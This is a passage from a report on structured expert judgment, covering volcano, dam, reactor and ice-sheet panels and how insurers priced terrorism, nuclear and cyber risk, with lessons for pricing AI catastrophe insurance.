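A typical expert's 90% ranges contained only five of the 14 answers. Averaging the nine experts' distributions with equal weights, without any discussion or scoring, produced ranges that contained 13. Discussion helped individuals the most, typically adding two or three answers to the number their ranges contained. Performance weights made the pooled 90% ranges narrower without changing how many answers they contained. After discussion, two of the four versions of performance weights scored below equal weights. The differences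 between equal and performance weights could easily be chance, because there were so few experts and questions and the weights were scored on the same questions that produced them. The gap between one expert and any pool is much larger and is consistent with other engineering studies.

A larger study, *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, gave a similar ranking. It used forecasts by 58 experts, in eight groups, of 13 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group scored 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 to 0.60 with the best versions of performance weights. The calibration scores were the same, so the gain again came from narrower ranges. Averaging the experts' low, middle and high points, as IDEA studies usually do, scored only 0.14. Hemming and colleagues found no guarantee that performance weights would improve a given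 group's result.

### Seed questions with a common cause

All these tests treat the seed questions as separate pieces of evidence, but they often are not. One panel on political violence had 21 seed questions, eight of which asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If attacks rose that year by more than anyone expected, all eight answers would be above every expert's 50% point. The calibration formula would count this as eight mistakes, although the experts had missed only one worldwide change.

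In October 2026, Calleo simulated experts whose ranges were exactly right for each question taken alone, but whose seed questions shared a common cause. About 5% of such experts should have a calibration score below 0.05. With the strongest dependence he tried, 14% did with ten seed questions, 25% with 20, and 68% with 100. Few panels use close to 100 questions, so the lower figures are closer to normal practice. Adding questions makes the problem worse because the formula counts each one as new evidence. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions provides at most as much evidence as about 15 independent ones.

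Calleo then estimated the dependence among questions in three real studies. The 21 questions on political violence were worth about 11 independent ones. In a similar study of terrorism and conflict, 18 were worth 13, and in one of oil and economic growth, 20 were worth 11. These figures depend on assumptions about which questions are related, and other reasonable assumptions gave between 8 and 15. Most of the experts still scored very badly after the correction. Across 45 published studies, 75% of experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If the seed questions in those studies were worth only half their number, the share would be 53%.

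Correcting the scores did not improve the pooled forecasts either. In Calleo's simulations with 20 seed questions, performance weights based on uncorrected scores, with no cut-off, had errors 16% to 19% lower than equal weights on new questions. Corrected scores did about as well or slightly worse. The uncorrected scores rated every expert too low, but they still took weight mostly from the experts who deserved less. The usual practice of choosing the cut-off that gives the pool its best score did much less well. It gave one or two experts nearly all the weight, and its errors ranged from 6% lower than those of equal weights to 1% higher. However, the proof that experts do best in the long run by answering honestly depends on having a cut-off.

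Dependence between questions also weakens the evidence from held-back questions. If a worldwide rise in attacks affects both the questions that set the weights and the questions that test them, an expert who happened to guess high will do well on both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split. No one has yet repeated the comparison that way, so the 42 wins in 49 studies probably overstate the case for performance weights. The answers to seed questions about AI would often share a cause, since a fault in one widely used model could raise the number of incidents in ten industries at once.

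### What the scores cannot test

The price of catastrophe cover depends on probabilities such as 1 in 1,000, but the seed questions test experts only on their 5%, 50% and 95% points. Two experts could give the same answers to every seed question and receive identical scores, even if their probabilities for the worst outcomes differed by a factor of 100.

The classical model produces a 1-in-1,000 value, but most of that value comes from a convention for filling in the tail. Suppose an expert's 95% point for a loss is $100 million, and the panel's answers run from zero to $200 million. The analyst extends the background range to $220 million and spreads the last 5% of the expert's probability evenly between $100 million and $220 million. Her 1-in-1,000 loss is then about $218 million. If another member of the panel had answered $1 billion, the range would end at $1.1 billion and her 1-in-1,000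 loss would be $1.08 billion, although none of her answers had changed. This would happen even if the other expert had zero weight.

An analyst could ask experts for more extreme values, such as one that the truth has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding, but checking them would take far more questions. A surprise occurs when the truth exceeds the expert's stated value. The table shows how many independent questions the analyst would need for an 80% chance of catching an expert who understates the probability of a surprise, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an accurate one.

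| Stated chance of a surprise | Questions per expected surprise, if the expert is right | Questions to catch a tenfold understatement | Questions to catch a twofold understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20 | 5 | about 170 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 30 | about 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 300 | about 9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 3,000 | about 90,000 |

Seed questions are good at exposing severe overconfidence, as the top row shows. Five or ten questions are enough to catch an expert whose 95% points are exceeded half the time. Detecting the same tenfold error at the 1-in-1,000 level would take about 300 independent questions, and most studies have 10 to 20. A twofold error, which would double or halve the expected loss, is not practical to detect at any of these levels. A larger panel does not help, because ten experts who answer the same 30 questions are still tested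 against only 30 outcomes.

Even 300 questions would test the experts only on the kind of quantity that the questions covered. An expert could learn to give sound 1-in-1,000 values for monthly counts of software faults, where data are plentiful, and still be wrong about an AI catastrophe that has never happened. A later section considers whether experts who forecast ordinary AI questions well also tend to have good judgment about catastrophe.

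## Use of expert panels for volcanoes, dams, reactors and ice sheets

Expert panels have assessed an erupting volcano, old dams, reactor accidents and the melting of the polar ice sheets. These four cases show how clients used the panels' answers and, in some cases, whether later events matched them. People who ran the panels wrote most of the published accounts. Willy Aspinall, a risk specialist at the University of Bristol, worked on the volcano, dams and ice sheets, and Cooke worked on the reactors and ice sheets.

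### Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, began erupting in July 1995. The main danger is pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot ash, gas and rock that form when part of the lava dome at the summit collapses. One killed 19 people in June 1997. *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) puts the economic losses at more than $1 billion by 2001. The governments of Montserrat and Britain commissioned a panel of scientists, which made its first full assessment in December 1997 and later became the Scientific Advisory Committee. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that the panel kept the same method from then on so that officials could compare assessments.

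The scientists wanted to avoid a repeat of 1976, when volcanologists on the nearby island of Guadeloupe disagreed publicly over whether a restless volcano would erupt. The authorities evacuated the area for three months, at a cost of several hundred million dollars, but no major eruption followed (Sparks and Aspinall 2004, *Volcanic Activity*).

On Montserrat, the experts study measurements of earthquakes, ground movement and gas, look at computer models, and discuss what similar volcanoes have done. Each expert then gives probabilities for 10 to 30 scenarios, usually for the year ahead, and the analyst uses the classical model to combine the answers. In one example from *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), the pooled probability that the next significant development within a year would be fresh lava was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. A computer then simulates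 many possible futures from the pooled distributions to estimate the yearly risk of death for a person in each part of the island and the chance that the volcano will kill more than any given number of people.

In 2002 the lava dome on Montserrat was growing above the Belham Valley, where people still lived, and the panel had to estimate the chance that a flow would reach them within six months. It split the problem into smaller questions, such as how often large collapses happen, which way the dome was growing, and whether it might collapse in another direction first. Past flows and a computer model indicated that a collapse of 3 million cubic meters would probably reach the lower valley. The experts estimated what the models did not cover, such as the behavior of the ash clouds that spill out of valleys. The authorities evacuated the area on October 8, 2002, which by the panel's calculation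 cut the island's risk of mass deaths by a factor of ten. In July 2003 a huge collapse went east instead, and residents returned in August. The panel had allowed for a collapse in another direction, so this outcome does not show that it was wrong.

A fair test needs many forecasts. Aspinall compared 110 of the panel's probabilities with what happened, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). The skill score then measures the improvement over a simple baseline:

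skill score = (baseline's Brier score − panel's Brier score) / baseline's Brier score

If an event happens in one year out of five, a constant baseline forecast of 20% has an average Brier score of 0.16. A panel that scored 0.12 would have a skill score of 0.25 (1 − 0.12/0.16). The actual panel had a positive skill score for 84 of the 110 forecasts, including 61 of the 75 that concerned threats to life. Aspinall attributes some of the failures to caution about life-threatening scenarios.

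The 110 forecasts are better evidence than most panels have, but they were compared with an uninformed baseline, which experts with daily monitoring data should beat. The forecasts are also too few to test probabilities such as 1 in 1,000, where detecting even a tenfold error takes about 300 independent questions.

The estimates' influence on decisions is harder to establish. University of Bristol's *Volcanic Risk Reduction*, written to demonstrate the value of the university's research, credits the work with helping to plan new settlement in the north of the island. It also describes a study of sand exports from the abandoned port of Plymouth. The committee estimated that workers there would face 8 to 20 times the risk of British mining and quarry workers, and the government allowed controlled exports. Aspinall and Wadge are more cautious, saying that few if any decisions on danger-zone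 boundaries can be traced to specific advice, although most were consistent with it. They also report that the volcano had killed no one since June 1997.

Volcanologists can find seed questions because small eruptions are common, even though the largest are rare. Sparks and Aspinall put the worldwide rate at 10 to 20 small events a month, against about one a century for eruptions of more than 10 cubic kilometers. The Montserrat volcano alone exploded 75 times in one month in 1997. Bevilacqua, de’Michieli Vitturi and colleagues took seed questions for a 2023 panel on Kolumbo, an undersea volcano in Greece, from a worldwide catalog of eruptions (*Kolumbo Volcano, Greece*, 2025).

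### British embankment dams

Many British dams are banks of earth with a clay core, built before modern engineering and without instruments inside. Water leaking through such a dam can cause internal erosion, carrying away soil from within until the dam fails. Defra, the British environment department, wanted a cheap way to detect this early. *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process* (Brown and Aspinall, 2004) describes the expert panel that helped. The main question was how quickly a dam deteriorates once someone notices a problem, since that determines how often engineers need to inspect it.

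Eleven experts took part in the final workshop: seven consulting engineers, two representatives of dam owners and two academics. They answered 74 questions, of which 11 were seed questions. The analysts had trouble finding seed questions that covered the subject and that most of the experts could not already answer. The experts had to answer during the workshop so that no one could look anything up.

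At an earlier workshop, the experts had split into two camps on some questions, one giving high values and the other low. Most of these splits disappeared after a longer discussion and the addition of the two academics. The analysts also limited how many experts the classical model could discard, raising the cut-off only as far as they could while keeping six of the eleven. The best of the six had about nine times the weight of the worst.

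The panel's best estimate was that the fastest 2% of dams with clay cores would fail within a day of detection, and that only the slowest 2% would last longer than about four months. Respondents to a separate questionnaire, sent to 117 dam owners, engineers and research bodies, judged from incidents they had dealt with that 75% of dams would have lasted longer than four months. The two sources differ widely on this question, though Brown and Aspinall call them broadly consistent overall.

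The respondents' estimates are hard to check against actual failures, because engineers lower the water as soon as a dam looks likely to fail. *Developments in management of reservoir safety in UK* reports about three such emergencies a year and no fatal dam failure since Parliament passed the first reservoir safety law in 1930. The respondents were therefore also guessing what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. Insurers would have the same problem if a developer shut down a dangerous AI system, since nobody would know how large the loss could have been.

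Engineers can calculate how much water flows through a crack of a given width, and the panel's answers to three questions about leakage looked reasonable compared with that calculation. There was no similar formula for the time to failure, and the experts' ranges for it were very wide.

### Reactor accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made heavy use of expert panels in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. Plants keep records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and engineers can combine these rates to estimate how often a reactor core will melt. There were no such records for what would happen after a melt, such as whether a hydrogen explosion would break open the containment building around the reactor. For these questions, the Commission trained experts in probability, gave them time to study the evidence, and averaged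 their distributions with equal weights. It then compared the estimated risks with its safety goals. None of the five plants has since had a severe accident, so the panels' answers remain mostly untested.

In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Union held joint expert panels on the effects of a reactor accident beyond the plant. The experts estimated how a radioactive cloud would spread, how much radioactive material would settle on the ground and enter food, and how the radiation would affect health. Their estimates were used in computer programs that calculate radiation doses and deaths. The nuclear studies in Cooke and Goossens' database, which include these panels, involved 98 experts who gave more than 20,000 probability distributions.

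Seed questions were easier to find for some of these subjects than others. Scientists can release a harmless tracer gas and measure its concentration downwind, so an analyst can ask experts to predict the readings. No one can run a comparable experiment for cancers that appear decades after exposure.

The organizers still weighted the experts equally in the joint study. Cooke and Goossens explain that the organizers had chosen the panels to represent different interest groups equally, and weighting by performance could have upset that balance. Equal weighting made the result easier for the groups to accept but lost the main benefit of the seed questions.

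Cooke and Goossens also quote advice to the Commission on earthquake risk, which aims to represent the views of the whole scientific community. Under that advice, one outlier on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if few other scientists share the outlier's view. For an insurer, the lower weight could cut the expected loss by a factor of about 20 if the outlier's probability is far above everyone else's.

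European officials also tested the classical model before adopting it for their own analysis of these programs, by having two teams recruit different experts and follow the same protocol. The two sets of results were very similar, according to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019). The answers therefore did not depend much on who chose the experts, although both groups could have shared the same mistakes.

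### Ice sheets and sea level

Bamber and colleagues organized the ice-sheet panel, which no regulator had commissioned, because coastal planners needed estimates of extreme sea-level rise that computer models of the ice sheets were not good enough to provide. Satellites had tracked the ice for only about 25 years. In early 2018, 13 experts met in Washington and nine near London to estimate how much snow the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would gain and how much ice they would lose. The analysts later left out two experts who had misunderstood the questions.

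The 16 seed questions came from the experts' own field. Glaciologists measure the gains and losses of many glaciers every year, so such questions are fairly easy to write. For example, a similar panel in 2012 had to estimate how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps gained or lost in 2009–10.

The experts' calibration scores differed by seven powers of ten, and only eight experts scored above 0.01. The test with held-back questions showed that their individual weights depended heavily on which seed questions were used. The cut-off with the best score would have kept only two experts. Bamber and colleagues kept all eight to represent both workshops, which lowered the pool's score only from 0.49 to 0.48. Dropping any single seed question changed the eight-expert pool very little compared with the differences among the experts.

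The table shows the pooled estimates of how far melting ice sheets would raise the sea under two levels of warming by 2100.

| Year | Median, 2°C warming | 95% point, 2°C warming | Median, 5°C warming | 95% point, 5°C warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 cm | 27 cm | 12 cm | 38 cm |
| 2100 | 26 cm | 81 cm | 51 cm | 178 cm |
| 2200 | 72 cm | 231 cm | 130 cm | 750 cm |
| 2300 | 120 cm | 426 cm | 225 cm | 988 cm |

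The tail grows much faster than the median. For East Antarctica in 2200, with 5°C of warming, the median contribution to sea-level rise is 6 cm, but the mean is 48 cm because of a small chance of a rise of several meters. An insurer's expected loss is also a mean, so most of it can come from outcomes that most experts consider unlikely.

In the 2012 panel, weighting the nine experts equally gave a mean sea-level rise of 62 cm by 2100 for 3°C of warming. Weighting them by performance, which left only two with any weight, gave a mean of 34 cm and lowered the 95th percentile from 112 cm to 72 cm. If insurers had priced a loss in proportion to the mean rise, performance weights would have cut the premium by about 45%.

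Bamber and colleagues also asked the experts whether extremes would occur together. For example, if melting in Greenland exceeded an expert's 95% point, how likely was the flow of ice into the sea to exceed its 95% point too? If the two were independent, the answer would be 5%. The experts thought that some of these processes were linked, since the same warming drives them. For 2300, with 5°C of warming, these links raised the 95% point for the total from 823 cm to 966 cm. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke again found that such links make extreme outcomes more likely in their 2024 reanalysis, *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. Insurers face the same issue when one AI model serves many customers.

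Bamber and colleagues found that experts' uncertainty about ice sheets had grown since 2012 despite further research, probably because scientists had discovered new ways for ice sheets to collapse. The comparison is only approximate because the 2012 panel and the later one answered different questions.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used the 2018 panel's results for the high-end case in its 2021 report. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives the IPCC's 83% point for total sea-level rise by 2100 in that case as 1.61 meters. Bamber and colleagues got 1.74 meters by adding other causes of sea-level rise to the panel's results. Because the IPCC used the panel's work, the agreement between the two figures is not an independent check. Measurements will take decades to help check the estimates, and even in 2050 the medians for the two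 levels of warming differ by only 2 cm.

### Conditions to check for AI

The four cases differ most in what people could measure and in how well events have tested the answers.

| Case | What the experts estimated | Related quantities that people can measure | Test by later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montserrat | Chance of a dangerous eruption within about a year | Smaller eruptions, earthquakes, gas, ground movement | 110 forecasts |
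| British dams | Time from detection to failure | Leakage rates, past incidents | None, because engineers step in |
| Reactors | Damage inside the plant and harm outside it | Equipment failures, tracer gas experiments | Almost none |
| Ice sheets | Sea-level rise up to 2300 | Yearly changes in glaciers | None for decades |

Only the Montserrat volcano panel has a substantial record of forecasts and outcomes. The other examples show that a panel can produce a usable answer, but not that the answer was right.

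The method works best when the process behind the danger stays the same. The Montserrat volcano panel treats each estimate as valid only until the next significant event. An AI panel could likewise list in advance the events that would cancel its estimates, such as the release of a much more capable model. If several of these happen each year, one session cannot support a twelve-month policy. Analysts could also check whether experts who are well calibrated on questions about one generation of AI models remain so on the next. Human choices make the process less stable. Colson and Cooke cite risk analyst Granger Morgan's warning that there may be no predictive expertise for outcomes that depend heavily on behavior. An analyst could map the steps leading to each type of AI loss and mark those that depend on decisions by attackers, companies or courts.

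Good scores on seed questions do not protect a panel against a false assumption that all its members share. Aspinall describes a panel on XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to human disease. After answering 15 usable seed questions, the experts estimated that about 1 in 279 American adults carried it. Scientists later concluded that the virus was a laboratory contaminant and the reported infections were not real.

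The seed questions, which ask about measurable quantities, also need to be closely related to the catastrophe. For AI, an analyst could try to list at least 15 quantities whose values will come out within a few months, and explain how each is connected to the insured loss. For a shared-model loss, the number of customers affected by each failure at a large AI provider would be a reasonable candidate, but the number of deepfakes would not. Cooke and Goossens suggest asking the client whether an expert who did badly on the seed questions should have as much influence on the target question as one who did well. If the client says yes, the seed questions are not relevant enough.

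Experts should have little to gain from the answer, but few panels have fully met this condition. The dam panel included owners' representatives, and the reactor panels balanced interest groups instead of excluding them. An AI panel could publish each member's employer, shareholdings and consulting income, then recalculate the result without employees of AI companies, and again without members of groups that campaign against those companies. If the probability changes by a factor of ten, the price depends mainly on who was invited. Having a different recruiter assemble a second panel, as in the European reactor study, would test this more thoroughly but roughly double the cost.

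Repeated sessions let experts learn and analysts collect results. Bamber and colleagues count more than 70 elicitations by Montserrat's scientists, and the committee held its 30th meeting in November 2025, according to Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30*. An AI insurer should check whether it can pay for the same panel to answer the same questions every year, and how many forecasts will have outcomes by the next renewal. If none will, repeating the sessions may show how opinions change but not whether they are improving.

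Even if a client agrees to the method in advance, others who must accept the numbers may reject them. After the Gulf War, Kuwait claimed compensation for deaths and supported its claim with an expert elicitation by Harvard researchers. Six experts gave best estimates of 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874 deaths. Weighting the experts by performance gave 35 deaths, with a range from 16 to 54, and weighting them equally gave 82, with a range from 18 to 400. Aspinall reports that the United Nations commission handling the claim refused to admit this kind of evidence because it was "not actual data". Before paying for a panel, an insurer could ask its regulator and reinsurers whether they would accept a premium calculated from expert judgment.

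## How insurers have priced terrorism, nuclear and cyber risk with little data

In early 2003, insurers needed a price for terrorism cover, and the estimates available to them came largely from people who had worked in intelligence and counterterrorism. American regulators had to decide whether to accept prices based on this expert judgment. Terrorism cover is the closest precedent for pricing AI catastrophe risk. Insurers have also sold cover for nuclear accidents and cyberattacks with few past claims to guide them.

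### Terrorism models

Before September 11, 2001, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though other organizations funded the research. In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which committed the government to sharing the largest losses. In return, insurers had to offer terrorism cover to all commercial customers by February 24, 2003, which gave them about three months to price it.

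By 2003, AIR Worldwide, a company that modeled hurricanes and earthquakes for insurers, had released a terrorism model. Engineers could calculate the damage from a bomb of a given size at any of more than 300,000 possible targets, but not how often terrorists would attack, so AIR asked specialists with experience at the FBI, the CIA and the Departments of Defense and Energy. It used the Delphi method to collect and combine their answers anonymously. AIR's project manager, Jack Seaquist, said the experts' views on how attacks would be distributed mattered more than their views on the total number, according to Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003). The distribution determines how much higher the premium should be for a Manhattan office than for a farm. The total still matters, because an error in it makes every premium wrong by the same factor.

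Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models*, use AIR's technical documents to describe the experts' work. The experts considered Islamist extremists, groups sponsored by foreign states, and domestic terrorists. For each type of group and weapon, they broke a plot into steps and estimated each step's chance of success and the resources, skill and time it needed. For example, a plot with four steps that each have a 50% chance of success has about a 6% chance of succeeding overall. The experts also judged which weapons, cities and targets each type of group would choose, and whether it would launch several attacks at once.

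Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a rival modeling company, released its own model in September 2002. RMS consulted senior officials from a forum sponsored by the CIA and added game theory, the mathematics of how opponents respond to each other. The model assumed that terrorists seek the greatest effect but move to easier targets when security improves, so protecting one building raised the risk to others. It covered about 1,500 targets and 16 types of attack.

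RMS estimated how many attacks terrorists would attempt each year and what share the authorities would stop. If terrorists attempt ten attacks, raising that share from 90% to 95% halves the expected number of successful attacks, from one to 0.5, so the estimate is very sensitive to the share stopped. Ulrich (2006) testified for RMS in *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market* that the company had no access to classified information and so could not count plots that the government had kept secret. He asked for simple totals of foiled plots. An AI panel would have a similar problem if developers did not disclose dangerous failures that their safeguards had caught.

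RMS had records of more than 24,000 terrorist events worldwide, which helped it estimate the distribution of attacks. For example, about 45% of large jihadist attacks had struck a country's political or economic capital. It had much less data on chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, so it relied on expert opinion and sources such as a survey of what jihadist websites said about these weapons. Accounts of the two models do not mention any seed questions.

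Besides using the probabilities, insurers limited their exposure with rules that don't require an estimate of how likely an attack is. Ulrich described a company that might insure no more than $500 million of value within 400 meters of any point, or make sure that a two-ton truck bomb anywhere in the country would cost it no more than $100 million.

### The dispute over terrorism rates

AIR belonged to the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which files loss costs (estimates of expected loss) with state regulators on behalf of many insurers. ISO used AIR's model to propose three tiers of cities. The most expensive tier included New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco. The middle tier included Boston, Los Angeles, Houston and Seattle, and everywhere else was in the cheapest tier.

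In PropertyCasualty360's *Terror Price Battles Begin* (2003), Larry Mirel, the insurance commissioner of the District of Columbia, called ISO's assumptions "off-the-wall". Under ISO's figures, a business in the District was twice as likely to be attacked as one across the border in Virginia, even though terrorists had struck the Pentagon, in Virginia, on September 11. Mirel also said that two department stores on opposite sides of a street, one in the District and one in Maryland, would pay very different prices. He believed that ISO had singled out the District only because its experts had told it to, and he wanted insurers to spread the cost more widely.

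New York's insurance superintendent, Gregory Serio, agreed with Mirel that the prices varied too much from place to place. He wanted prices based on past losses and told state legislators, "We don't allow modeling in New York." *ISO Terror Risk Analysis Scored* (Hays, 2003) reports that the chief American underwriter at the insurer AIG instead thought a single rate for all five boroughs of New York City was too crude, and that the model did not allow for terrorists changing targets as security improved.

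ISO reached an agreement with both regulators in February 2003. Hays reported the new loss costs:

| Area | Loss cost per $1 million of cover |
|---|---|
| Manhattan below 59th Street, commercial property | $300 |
| Rest of New York City | $180 |
| Rest of New York State | $10 |
| Downtown Washington, commercial property | $300 |
| Rest of Washington | $180 |
| Farther from Washington | $50 |

The $300 figure is the expected annual loss on a building worth about $1 million that has a 1-in-3,300 chance each year of total destruction, if the insurer paid the whole loss. The new rates addressed the complaint that outlying areas were paying the same as city centers. Insurance Journal reported that the New York agreement also capped any increase at 25%, so the final prices were partly a result of bargaining. No one could tell from past losses whether the right figure for Manhattan was closer to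 $30 or $3,000.

Regulators became more willing to accept the model. ISO updated its loss costs in late 2004, and 45 jurisdictions approved them, according to Claims Journal. Most of the changes were increases, because many cities and counties had moved from the cheapest tier to the middle one.

Insurers now mainly use three terrorism models, which can produce entirely different prices for the same buildings. One of them, Sunstone, belongs to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. It starts from past attacks and gives recent ones more weight, such as 0.65 for an attack in the last five years and 0.02 for one more than 25 years ago. Its analysts can then use their own judgment to raise or lower the frequency of each combination of weapon and target by up to 20%. Mitchell, who works at Guy Carpenter, and Silke criticize all three models for relying on qualitative judgment, and propose comparing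 their results on the same set of insured properties. They suspect that insurers find the models good enough partly because there have been few large losses since 2001.

### The federal backstop

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US government reimburses insurers for part of what they pay victims of an attack, and insurers pay no premium for this protection (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The program began as a three-year measure, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to the end of 2027.

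Under the 2019 extension of the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, an insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the previous year in the lines of business the program covers. The government then pays 80% of anything above that, provided the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and a $700 million loss would bear $300 million, made up of the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million. The government would pay the other $400 million and could recover some of it later through surcharges on commercial policyholders. Government payments stop once the industry's losses for the year reach $100 billion.

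Ulrich estimated in 2006 that insurers carried more than 80% of the expected yearly loss even with the federal backstop. RMS sold its model to insurers and supported extending the backstop, but the figure is plausible because moderate attacks are much more likely than huge ones. The backstop removed much of the extreme tail, where the experts' estimates were least reliable, and left insurers to price most of the rest. The broker Marsh told Congress in 2025 that the backstop was still critical, particularly for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, according to Carrier Management.

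The Treasury also collects data from insurers every year, including how much they would lose in an attack it describes. The answers show which insurers have too much property in one place, but not how likely the attack is. In a similar exercise for AI, each insurer could estimate what it would owe if one widely used model failed, even without an agreed probability of that failure.

As prices fell, the share of companies buying terrorism cover rose from 27% in 2003 to 58% in 2005, when it typically cost 3% to 5% of a company's total property premium, according to the U.S. Treasury. The fall in price is weak evidence that the early estimates were too high, because a few years without a large attack are likely under almost any estimate. Beshar (2013), testifying to a Senate committee for Marsh's parent company, said the government had paid nothing under the program by September 2013. The models'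 estimates of the largest losses therefore remain almost untested.

### The nuclear insurance pool

Power companies would not build nuclear plants in the 1950s without insurance, and no insurer wanted to cover one alone, so insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited a plant owner's liability for an accident to $560 million, of which private insurers covered $60 million and the government $500 million. Congress later shifted much of the upper layer to the industry. By 2005 the pool covered $300 million per site, and above that, the owners of all reactors had to contribute up to about $100 million per reactor, for a total of more than $10 billion, according to *TRIA and Beyond* (2005) by the Wharton Risk Management and Decision Processes Center.

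The pool charges each site a different premium. In 1981, premiums for $160 million of liability cover ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 a year, mainly because of the reactor's size and the number of people and value of property nearby. The pool's engineers also inspect each plant and can add a surcharge based on what they find. Trout cites research showing that these engineering ratings agree fairly well with the government's inspection reports and with the industry's safety index, which is usually confidential. Insurers could therefore tell better plants from worse ones even with hardly any claims data, although this does not show that the average premium was right.

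An analyst can work backward from a premium to the accident probability that would justify it. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, did this for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission:

implied probability = premium × share left after expenses × share of losses due to large accidents / cost of a large accident

The average liability premium was $380,000. About 70% of that remained after expenses, and large accidents accounted for about 99% of losses. If a large accident cost the pool $92.5 million on average, the implied probability of one is 380,000 × 0.70 × 0.99 / 92,500,000, or about 1 in 350 per reactor per year. The same calculation for other nuclear policies gave probabilities from about 1 in 190 to 1 in 570, before any adjustment for refunds, investment income or risk load.

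Trout sums up the study's estimate as about 1 in 400 and compares it with the 1 in 20,000 in the government's 1975 study of reactor accidents. He cites a 1992 review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as showing that the insurers' figure was more accurate. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the government's was for the melting of a reactor core, while the insurers' premiums covered any accident that led to a large claim.

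A bigger problem is that the 1981 premiums came two years after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chernick and colleagues counted one such accident in 517 reactor-years of American experience with the standard type of reactor. Insurers who priced the risk at about 1 in 400 may simply have learned from the accident.

Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, has a better test, because he uses premiums from before the accident. In a 1973 licensing hearing for Three Mile Island itself, Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, had worked out what the premiums implied. Wood compared the results for an accident with about as much liability damage as Three Mile Island, $25 million:

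| Source | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Government study, 1975 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Insurance premiums, 1973 | About 1 in 1,060 |
| Experience up to the accident | About 1 in 500 |

The premiums were off by a factor of about two, and the government study by a factor of 66. Wood calculated that if the government's figure had been right, the chance of such an accident in the first 500 reactor-years would have been only 1.5%. One accident is not enough to establish the true rate, but it makes the government's figure hard to defend for the reactors of that time.

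Extra charges for uncertainty do not explain the gap between the insurers and the government. The Wharton center describes a survey that asked underwriters what premium they would charge to insure a factory against an earthquake. When experts disagreed about the probability and the size of the loss was also uncertain, the underwriters quoted premiums 1.43 to 1.77 times as high as for a well-understood risk. The groups had only 6 to 23 underwriters each, but even a doubled premium would leave most of the thirtyfold difference unexplained.

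Wood warns against treating the probability implied by a premium as the insurers' own estimate. In 1973, nuclear insurers charged $1,000 for each million dollars of cover between $40 million and $95 million. After expenses, that left $580, which implies a chance of about 1 in 1,700 that an accident would reach those amounts. But the manager of the nuclear pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million. The $1,000 was therefore a minimum price, which insurers might have charged even if they thought the chance was much lower. A similar minimum would limit how much an expert panel's estimate of AI risk could affect the premium. If the panel put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $100 per million, but the insurer might still charge $1,000.

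Later experience has been closer to the government's figure. By a rough count, American plants have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island is the only core melt in a reactor of the standard type. That rate of 1 in 5,000 is about a twelfth of the insurers' implied 1 in 400 and four times the government's figure. Plants became safer after 1979, so the insurers may have been roughly right about the reactors they were insuring at the time. But an insurer that had kept charging for 1 in 400 would have charged far too much.

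Insurers could also absorb the loss if they had mispriced the risk. Chernick and colleagues calculated that the worst possible accident in 1980 would have cost the American pool and its reinsurers $460 million, half of which foreign reinsurers would have paid. The other half would have been about 4% of a year's profits for the large American insurers in the pool.

### Cyberattacks and the pandemic

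Cyber insurance has produced many more claims than nuclear insurance. In 2017, two global cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Yet the loss ratio for American cyber insurance that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout concludes that insurers had priced major cyberattacks fairly well. He adds that even the worst-hit specialist insurers rarely had loss ratios above about 130% and usually recovered within a year or two.

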